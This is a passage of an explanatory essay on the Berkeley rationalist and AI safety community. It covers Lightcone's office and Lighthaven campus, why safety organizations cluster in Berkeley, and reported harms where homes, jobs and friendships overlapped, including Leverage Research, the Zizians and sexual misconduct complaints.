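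Habryka also feared that some safety research had accelerated dangerous AI. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers they prefer. He thought this had removed an obstacle to selling AI products and so brought much more investment into AI. He also worried about Anthropic, because its plan seemed to depend on its leaders being more careful than their competitors. If they were not, the company would only add another competitor to the race.

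Pace gave more practical reasons. An office is hard to experiment with because its members expect a desk and otherwise want to be left alone. Lightcone had also committed to supporting many people it barely knew. MATS trainees stayed for two and a half months, and he thought a four-day workshop like AIRCS would have been a better way to decide whom to invest in. He had increasingly admitted people for a good reputation or a major grant rather than because he admired their work. Habryka regretted giving in to pressure to keep out interesting but slightly awkward people.

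Pace observed that few new projects had come out of collaborations in the office, except between people who had known each other for a long time. People ate lunch together and then went back to their own work. If he was right, long friendships mattered more than shared space in producing new projects.

His opinion may have been too gloomy, since he was explaining a decision to close. Before the announcement, he talked with the leaders of the three resident organizations and 13 other members, for about 45 minutes each, and learned of several good effects. People at other offices have been more enthusiastic. On Constellation's website, Jaime Sevilla, who runs the research group Epoch AI, praises the conversations he has at lunch, and a researcher from Redwood calls it the place with the world's highest density of AI safety talent. But Constellation chose these quotations to attract applicants,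 and none of them mentions a project that began there.

### Lighthaven

Lightcone had already bought the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down hotel in Berkeley, with a $16.5 million loan from Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype. It repaired the buildings and opened them in 2023 as Lighthaven, a campus for conferences, workshops and visiting programs. Pace had wanted something more like a continuing festival than an office, and the hotel was much better suited to that.

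*The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, a *New York Times* article reporting on a 2025 visit, describes a gated complex of five buildings that covers much of a city block and calls it "a temple to the pursuit of artificial intelligence". The people who use it tend to talk instead about fluffy slippers, whiteboards and small rooms where a conversation can continue after a talk. Organizers can rent the rooms for a few days and bring in people who don't live in Berkeley. An office with regular members is less suited to this.

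LessWrong's *Lighthaven* lists the main users of the campus as MATS, Manifest (a forecasting conference) and LessOnline (a gathering for readers and writers of LessWrong and related blogs). Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* counts more than 35 programs and large events in a single year, with many thousands of attendees. In August 2026 the campus hosted a regional effective altruism conference. *EAGxBerkeley 2026* announced three days of talks and workshops for around 500 people, on many causes besides AI. Lightcone has also sold hotel stays and rented out offices at Lighthaven, so it is providing desks again, though now as only part of the business.

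The campus roughly breaks even. CinnasVerses, who posts on a forum for critics of the community, quoted figures from a LessWrong post of June 2026. The campus took in $3.25 million in 2025, and events and hotel stays produced an operating profit of about $850,000. Interest on the $20 million mortgage is 5%, or $1 million a year, so the profit fell about $150,000 short of covering it. These figures are secondhand, but they fit Lightcone's own description of the project as having high revenue and high costs.

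Lighthaven's need for paying customers can conflict with its mission. A critic reported that Habryka was willing to let AI companies use Lighthaven, perhaps at a higher price, to recruit people to make AI more capable, and that some donors regretted their gifts when they heard this. Lightcone gives discounts to groups it thinks are doing good, but it rents to many others. Lighthaven therefore helps AI safety organizations meet, but Lightcone has little control over what they or anyone else does there.

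### Choosing Berkeley because others are there

When Lightcone's office closed, its tenants had a natural opportunity to leave the city. FAR.AI instead went on to run its own shared office in Berkeley, FAR Labs, and MATS used Lighthaven. Both stayed near the same colleagues after losing the office that had brought them together, which suggests that they valued the colleagues more than the building. Neither organization had a documented link to the meetups of 2010 to 2013.

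Proximity to other people is part of what Constellation offers. In *General Hosting & Visitors*, it invites established groups whose work "benefits from proximity to our network". It also runs an incubator that gives new organizations an office, practical help and introductions to experts. Founders who join the incubator are likely to hire people in Berkeley, which gives later founders another reason to come.

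Constellation has grown quickly, according to its job advertisements. An older one mentioned more than 100 people a week on four floors of an office building. In 2026, Constellation's *Program Coordinator (UX)* put the number at more than 200 a week, from dozens of AI safety organizations, and its *Senior Business Operations Generalist* put it at more than 250. Constellation has not explained why the two 2026 figures differ.

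Nobody seems to have counted the AI safety workers in Berkeley. A 2025 estimate put the worldwide total at about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy. The 250 people at Constellation would be 23% of that total. The comparison is rough, because some of them are visitors or work there only part of the week, and the world total has probably grown since. But MIRI, CHAI and FAR.AI have their own offices elsewhere in Berkeley. Hundreds of people almost certainly work on AI safety in the city, and they are probably a large minority of those employed full time by dedicated safety organizations.

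People have paid high rents to join the community in Berkeley. In 2022 a single room within 15 minutes' walk of the two downtown offices usually cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month, and young people often shared bedrooms. Two AI safety researchers in Reno advertised a spare room for $400 to rationalists in *The rationalist community's location problem*. It was still empty in September 2021, about a year after the discussion began, though they admitted they hadn't tried very hard to fill it. Even so, cheap housing with two people in the same field had not been enough to start a second hub.

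Another reader in that discussion thought the whole community was taking too great a risk by gathering in one place, because if a dangerous idea or a bad habit spread through the hub, there would be few strong groups elsewhere to correct it. The same reader doubted that the Bay Area was very convenient, since crossing it can take as long as a flight between European cities. That objection is fair for the region but weaker for Berkeley, where people could walk from one office to the other.

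### The university, the companies and the donors

In biology, a "founder effect" is the lasting influence that a few early settlers can have on a population. Applied to Berkeley, the term means that MIRI, CFAR and their friends settled there first and later organizations followed them. MIRI had itself moved from elsewhere, and so had GiveWell, partly to be near donors. One effective altruist therefore joked that "funders' effects" would be a better name.

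#### The University of California

UC Berkeley is the best explanation for CHAI. It also supplies professors, students and a reason for academics to visit, and it was one of MIRI's reasons for moving downtown in 2013. It explains MATS less well. MATS started with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative but brought its trainees to Berkeley in the summer of 2022. Stanford is just as strong in computer science, so proximity to a great university would have been a reason to stay there. Berkeley had the other safety researchers and offices willing to host trainees.

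#### AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have large research groups farther south. A safety organization that wants to hire machine learning engineers, or influence the people who build the most capable models, has good reason to be in the Bay Area even if it has no connection to LessWrong meetups. An organization choosing a location today might well go there for this reason alone. But being near these companies doesn't explain the choice of Berkeley well, because an office in San Francisco would be closer to OpenAI and Anthropic.

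Habryka thought that rationalists, effective altruists and their ideas about AI had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, the companies are not an entirely separate cause. But these ideas spread mainly through writing. DeepMind started in London, and people could read Yudkowsky anywhere, so any influence his essays had on AI companies is weak evidence that living in Berkeley mattered.

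#### Effective altruism and its money

Six of the nine organizations in the table started, at least under their present names, in 2021 or later, about ten years after the institute came to Berkeley. If the early community had been enough to produce new organizations, more of them should have appeared between 2013 and 2020. By 2021 AI had become much more capable, and donors had far more money for AI safety work. Lightcone got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and, in 2022, FTX's charitable fund. Constellation's early occupants included more groups from effective altruism than from the old rationalist community.

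The rationalist and effective altruist movements overlapped so much that they are hard to separate. In Berkeley, many effective altruists had read the Sequences and lived in rationalist houses. But Habryka thought effective altruism had recruited so aggressively that it had displaced much of the rationalist community there. He regretted this because he trusted the rationalists to think more clearly about AI. One effective altruist who read his account disagreed, and thought the rationalists had few visible achievements of their own apart from inspiring some very able people to work on AI, which by Habryka's own reasoning might have made things worse.

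The donors explain the timing better than the founder effect does, but they don't explain the choice of city. Open Philanthropy and GiveWell had their offices in San Francisco, where the effective altruist community was less focused on AI. Most likely, the companies and donors made the Bay Area attractive and paid for the growth, while the people already in Berkeley drew much of that growth to their side of the bay. If MIRI had stayed near Santa Clara, the region would probably have a similar number of AI safety organizations today, but more of them might be in Silicon Valley or San Francisco.

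Even if Berkeley had a large role in dedicated AI safety organizations, that would not mean it had a large role in the whole subject, because most of the growth in research has come from people outside the organizations that Berkeley is known for. In one automated count of AI safety papers, a known safety organization or funder had supported five of nine papers in 2019 (56%) and 150 of 954 in 2026 (16%). An AI model picked out the papers from their titles and abstracts, and the 2019 share is based on only nine papers, but the decline is clear enough.

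### Oxford and London

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, several years before any rationalist group house opened in Berkeley. The University of Oxford housed the institute until 2024. Its researchers worked on existential risk, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began there before becoming independent. London has Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023 to test advanced models.

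Large programs have grown in London and Washington without a neighborhood of rationalist houses. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, a record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships in those cities that year. That is almost five times the 15 people who lived in Benton House for about as long in the summer of 2009. Fellows can now learn the work in cities where the main attraction is a government or a company.

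Oxford always had some ties to the Berkeley community. Bostrom's institute sponsored Overcoming Bias in its early years, many rationalists spent time in the city, and the Centre for Effective Altruism had houses for its interns there. The comparison is therefore between two places that shared many ideas. Oxford had a university institute at the center, with salaries and academic titles, while Berkeley had a nonprofit surrounded by volunteers and shared houses. Both produced AI safety organizations, so group houses like Berkeley's were not necessary, at least where something else could support people while they worked.

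London also received some of its programs from Berkeley, including its branch of MATS, and people move between the two in both directions. In *Reflections on AISI*, a researcher at the AI Security Institute announced that they were returning to the Bay Area to start a nonprofit for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The researcher was returning for family reasons, so the nonprofit would add to a count of Bay Area safety organizations without showing that the hub attracts founders.

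## Did sharing homes, friends and employers cause harm?

In Berkeley, one circle of people could supply a person's room, job, friends and partner. Critics argue that this made it very hard to leave or complain, because a quarrel with someone influential could take away all four. *Silicon Valley's Rabbit Hole Problem*, an EA Forum essay written partly by women who left, applies this argument to sexual assault in the Bay Area. It argues that the assaults alone, though severe, do not explain why victims gave up so much. One woman held a "funeral" to say goodbye to her career, friends and chosen family.

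Relying on the same people for a home, a job, friends and a partner raises the chance of losing all four at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a person has a one-in-ten chance of losing each in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all four in the same year is one in 10,000. If all four depend on the good opinion of the same people, it could be as high as one in ten. The average number of losses is 0.4 a year in both cases, but only someone whose risks are independent can usually stay with friends after losing a home, or live on a salary after a breakup. Someone who could lose everything at once has a strong reason to keep quiet about mistreatment, which also makes it safer for others to mistreat them.

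### How much of this existed by 2013

Some of this sharing existed from the beginning. The Singularity Institute gave its visiting fellows beds, food and work but no salary, so a fellow who fell out with the staff could have lost all three. Most fellows, though, stayed for only weeks or months and had somewhere to return to. Members of the New York group dated each other, and one reader responded with "Cult alert" in 2011. Leverage Research's staff were living together by 2012.

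Few people could lose a career this way, because the institute had only a handful of staff and the community offered few other jobs. Bloomberg reported that Open Philanthropy's grants for long-term future causes rose from $2 million in 2015 to more than $100 million in 2021. By then, someone's reputation in the community could affect their prospects with many employers and funders. Secret research and long sessions of amateur therapy between colleagues also mostly came after 2013.

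### Why some groups went wrong

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the community, interviewed ten people connected with its more troubled groups for the *Asterisk* article *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), and also spoke to people who knew the community's early years. The interviewees included Brennan's former partners, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. They probably spoke more frankly than they would have to a stranger, but it was also hard for Brennan to criticize the circle without upsetting friends.

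Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them apparently harmless. Brennan's article focuses on Leverage, the Zizians and Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp led by Brent Dill. Brennan compared them with Benton House, where Mike Blume had arrived depressed and lonely. Blume recalled getting out of bed by telling himself that the whole future depended on his learning to program, but he didn't think anyone could live like that forever.

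Blume was therefore vulnerable, believed completely in the cause, and lived with the people he worked with. Yet the people around him helped him learn useful skills, become less depressed and make his life more stable. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health. Brennan concluded that vulnerability could not be the whole explanation.

Brennan gave more weight to how people spent their days. The healthier groups had tasks with results that outsiders could see, such as writing papers or building a dome in the desert. The others talked for hours about psychology and each other's motives. One interviewee remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signaled an intention to let down one's comrades. Isolation made this worse, because members had nobody outside the group to ask whether their ideas were reasonable.

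Most of the interviewees thought the beliefs themselves had caused the most harm. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, which means acting on everything a belief implies, and people with "agency", who pursue their goals even if they have to break rules. Brennan credits these habits with the community's early warnings about COVID-19 and AI. But if an unusual theory of the mind is wrong, someone who runs their life by it will do more harm than someone who only discusses it.

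The comparison is limited because Brennan mostly chose groups that had turned out badly, so it is hard to know how many harmless households also had long talks about feelings and few outside friends. Even so, Benton House shows that people with enormous ambitions could live and work together without this kind of harm.

Brennan also writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky stayed out of community-building from Benton House onward and had little interest in running a cult. This is fair if community-building means managing the community's houses and organizations, but it understates his influence. He wrote a series urging readers to form communities in 2009, advised the New York group on whom to remove in 2011, and taught at the rationality camps in 2012.

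### Leverage Research

Leverage came closest to supplying everything a person needed. Geoff Anders, a philosopher, founded it in 2011 to improve the world by first understanding the human mind. In *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026), Lydia Laurenson describes how its staff moved from a New York brownstone to a house in Oakland and, about a year later, to a four-story apartment building. Many lived in buildings that Leverage's leaders controlled, and those from abroad had visas tied to their jobs. Colleagues dated each other and acted as each other's therapists, though few had professional training. Professional fact-checkers reviewed Laurenson's article, but one of her main sources is a close friend.

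The therapy started with "charting", which meant diagramming the beliefs behind a habit someone wanted to change. Some people found it very useful. One man became less anxious about walking past strangers, and a woman said her severe headaches were still much better eight years later. From 2017 staff also practiced "bodywork", a kind of therapeutic touch. By 2018 some were having panic attacks, and some feared that harmful mental "objects", which a few called demons, could pass from one person to another.

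On July 4, 2018, Emily Crotteau, one of the most skilled at bodywork, called a meeting about its dangers and recommended slowing down. She told Laurenson that Anders rebuked her for making others less willing to experiment. Anders said he had believed that she and her friends were trying to monopolize the practice. Crotteau considered leaving but stayed because she expected things to get worse and refused to abandon her colleagues. Friendship could thus keep someone from leaving even when their home and salary were not under threat.

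Romantic relationships complicated complaints. In April 2018 an employee who was in a relationship with Anders learned that he was secretly involved with another colleague. Anders told Laurenson that this was the worst thing he had done. Many staff also believed his relationships affected who received the organization's resources.

Anders broke up most of the organization in June 2019. Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, published her account on October 13, 2021, according to the EA Forum's entry on Leverage. She described months of near-constant terror that others would invade her mind, and recognized many of her symptoms in a list of the after-effects of cults. She also complained that trainers did deep psychological work with people they lived with, relied on for friendship or made funding decisions about. People in the last group would have to describe their weaknesses to someone who could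 affect their income.

Former colleagues supported Zoe Curzi but disputed some details of her account. Curzi believed that at least one person had had a "psychic break". The person she most likely meant denied it, and their boss remembered them working normally. Laurenson found little evidence that anyone at Leverage had become psychotic. In *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* (2021), a LessWrong discussion, someone who had visited Leverage for a couple of months in 2014 confirmed much of the earlier background. The visitor said people worked about 80 hours a week and planned to turn themselves into figures like Elon Musk, but had heard no talk of demons.

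An inquiry that Leverage published in 2022 attributed many of the bad experiences to an intense and socially complicated project and to the difficulty of psychological self-improvement. Crotteau and another former employee had taken part hoping for some accountability, and felt that the inquiry "whitewashed" what had happened. One outside reader thought it plausible that three to five of about 45 people (7% to 11%) had extremely negative experiences. But some people with largely negative experiences refused to talk to the investigators, so this count could easily be too low.

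The differences within Leverage are the best evidence on the effect of shared housing. Brennan's interviewees thought the research groups with practical goals, including one that launched a cryptocurrency, were healthier than those devoted to psychology. Many members of both kinds of group lived in the same buildings and shared a social circle, so living and socializing together was not enough to cause the worst problems. The steadier people may have chosen the practical work, but the comparison supports Brennan's emphasis on what groups did together.

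### Breakdowns around MIRI and CFAR

Curzi's account prompted Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, to publish *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) later that month. She argued that most of what people condemned at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. In October 2017 she had a psychotic break, during which she believed she had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers, and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She acknowledged that psychedelic drugs had played a part. At least three other people in the same social circle had also needed psychiatric hospital care.

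Taylor described an office where researchers were not supposed to ask each other about their projects. People discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, saying that discussing it might make AI come sooner. After work she mostly saw people from the same community, and they spent much of that time "debugging", in which one person helps another find and correct faults in their thinking. She wrote that Anna Salamon, then head of CFAR, did a lot of it, and that people higher up could debug others without letting others debug them. Taylor and others also grew distant from old friends and family.

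She did not regret choosing MIRI over a job at Google. She had made many of her friends through the community and done some of her best research at MIRI. She says little about housing beyond mentioning one close friendship with a housemate. Her case is better evidence about the overlap between work and friendship, but secrecy, drugs and fear of AI are other possible causes of harm.

Nate Soares, who led MIRI when the post appeared, replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood him. For instance, he said that he had offered one idea for preventing an AI disaster as a tentative example, and that by "we" he had meant humanity rather than MIRI. Salamon told Taylor that some people had hoped to become like Elon Musk, but that the community usually accepted those who did not want to change themselves. Someone who had spent six years at CFAR and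 then MIRI described a very different experience, but did not think this made Taylor's account false.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger, disagreed more sharply. He thought the breakdowns were connected less with MIRI and CFAR than with people around Michael Vassar, MIRI's former president. He alleged that Vassar had made people paranoid about the two organizations and encouraged them to take drugs, though he believed Vassar meant well. Vassar disputed this. After they talked, Alexander reported that they agreed there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017, and that Vassar had influenced some people in that part of the community but might not have been a central member of it.

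Taylor found Alexander's theory inconsistent, arguing that if occasional conversations with Vassar, or even knowing him through somebody else, could drive people mad, then Leverage's fear of contagious thoughts was not so absurd. Alexander admitted some inconsistency but did not want to ignore the pattern. Neither could establish how many breakdowns to expect among people of similar age, drug use and mental health, so the cluster doesn't show which of them was right.

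### The Zizians

The Zizians, named after the blogger Ziz, were a small group that broke with the community around CFAR because its members considered that community corrupt. In 2019 police arrested several masked protesters from the group at a CFAR event. Brennan writes that members later stabbed their landlord with a sword and got into a shootout with police, and that people have linked the group to six violent deaths. In mid-2026 Laurenson still described the group's connection to the deaths as alleged.

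Community ties help explain how some of these people met and why they were angry with CFAR, but they explain the violence less well. Brennan thinks isolation made the group's ideas seem more plausible, but mainly blames an obscure version of decision theory under which members should always escalate when threatened. Maximilian Snyder, who allegedly murdered the main witness in a case against several members, seems to have had little contact with Ziz before his arrest beyond reading her blog. If so, he didn't depend on the group for a home or a job. Brennan had no former members to interview and calls this account speculative.

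### Complaints of sexual misconduct

In March 2023, Bloomberg reported on women who believed the community had punished them for complaining. LessWrong's *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* (2023) quotes the article at length and includes readers' reactions. Eight women told Bloomberg that harassment and abuse were distressingly common among rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Five said men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. One of these women said she lost job offers and speaking engagements after she confronted a prominent AI researcher. Rochelle Shen, who had run a group house close to the community, said a woman mediating a complaint urged her not to ruin the man's career and to consider the consequences for the community.

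Brent Dill's case is the best documented. In 2018, two former partners accused him of using drugs and emotional manipulation to pressure them into extreme sexual situations. Both had been 19, about half his age. Dill had volunteered and worked for CFAR, and a CFAR committee had looked into earlier complaints. The committee circulated a summary that largely cleared him, calling him an ally and "an important community hub and driver". After an outcry, CFAR apologized for a "terribly inadequate" response, disbanded the committee and banned Dill from its events. Dill did not respond to Bloomberg.

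CFAR has said publicly that it did not know about the abuse and acted quickly once it did, but should have noticed sooner. The committee's summary is still strong evidence for the critics' argument. People investigating a complaint should not have been weighing how useful the accused was to their own organization. A larger and less connected community could more easily have found investigators with no reason to consider that.

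Several LessWrong readers objected that the community had dealt with many of the allegations years earlier. Two of the stories seemed to be about a man whom several rationalist groups had already banned, and the Bloomberg article didn't mention the bans. One woman who worked on AI alignment said she had never experienced anything like what the article described. Another woman, an AI researcher who said she had suffered abuse in these communities, was horrified by how readers minimized the reports, and she no longer wanted to visit the site. Both accounts could be accurate, because an abuser doesn't mistreat everybody and often picks people who are isolated.

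### How common was serious harm?

Nobody has measured whether abuse was more common among rationalists than in similar communities, such as start-ups, graduate schools or churches. One reader of the Bloomberg discussion showed why women might have been at greater risk even if rationalist men behaved no worse than others. If 1% of men harass women, a community of 1,000 people that is 10% female has nine harassers and 100 women, while one with equal numbers of men and women has five harassers and 500 women. The first has nine times as many harassers per woman. The 1% is an invented figure, though the 10% roughly matches LessWrong's own surveys.

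Readers also argued about what they could infer from the number of complaints. Many victims never report an assault, but this is true in every community, so it is not by itself evidence that rationalists were worse than other groups. The women with the worst experiences may also have left, so asking only those who remained could make the community look safer than it was.

The published accusations involve only a few of the dozens of group houses in Berkeley and San Francisco, which suggests that serious abuse was not a normal result of sharing a house and that most problems were closer to the usual disputes over rent and dishes. But residents who could lose their home and friends by speaking up are the least likely to publish anything, so the lack of accusations is weaker evidence than it would be elsewhere. LessWrong's 2013 survey included a question about whether readers had dated people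 from the community, and could also have included one about whether they might lose their housing or job over a single quarrel.

Many members thought the closeness was good for them, sometimes even in groups that harmed others. A man who had been stuck in a dead-end job for years joined Black Lotus, where Dill put him in charge of building the camp. He led a dozen people, worked sixteen hours a day and discovered that he was good at it. Brennan also points out that transgender people whose families had cut them off could find acceptance in these groups. These members had more to gain than most from a group that provided everything, but also fewer places to go if it turned against them. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many such groups, told Brennan that people's experiences of the same organization often depended on whether they felt secure enough to object or leave.

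### Safeguards

After the Dill case, organizers relied mainly on bans and outside help. LessWrong also banned Dill, though the moderator responsible said the ban was for his behavior and patterns of argument rather than directly for the allegations. When CFAR faced serious allegations about another man, it consulted Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism, whom it considered trustworthy and good at spotting such problems. This was better than using a committee of the accused man's colleagues, though the two organizations' communities still overlapped.

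Bans worked only where organizers chose to enforce them. In 2020 the hosts of an unofficial online meetup invited a speaker whom other rationalist groups had banned, and nobody objected when they announced the talk on LessWrong. Salamon wrote in 2021 that she knew of no one putting in the time needed to safeguard a community of many hundreds, and that people disagreed about which safeguards were good ideas. One reader proposed warning newcomers at the start of every public event that a confident stranger might not represent the community.

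Brennan advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, have several friends who aren't rationalists, and be careful about joining a demanding group if they have nowhere else to go. Brennan also advises friends outside a troubled group to stay in touch without making its members defend it. Leverage staff who had to justify their employer at every party went to fewer parties, and so lost touch with people who might have helped them.

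Leverage made the largest changes. It promised to pay for former staff's therapy and named intermediaries for people who did not trust it. The organization that still uses the name is much smaller, and its employees no longer live together. No published figures show whether complaints fell after any of these measures. Even if Leverage's new staff are much happier, it would be hard to tell how much separate housing had helped, because the organization also shrank and gave up its program of psychological experiments.
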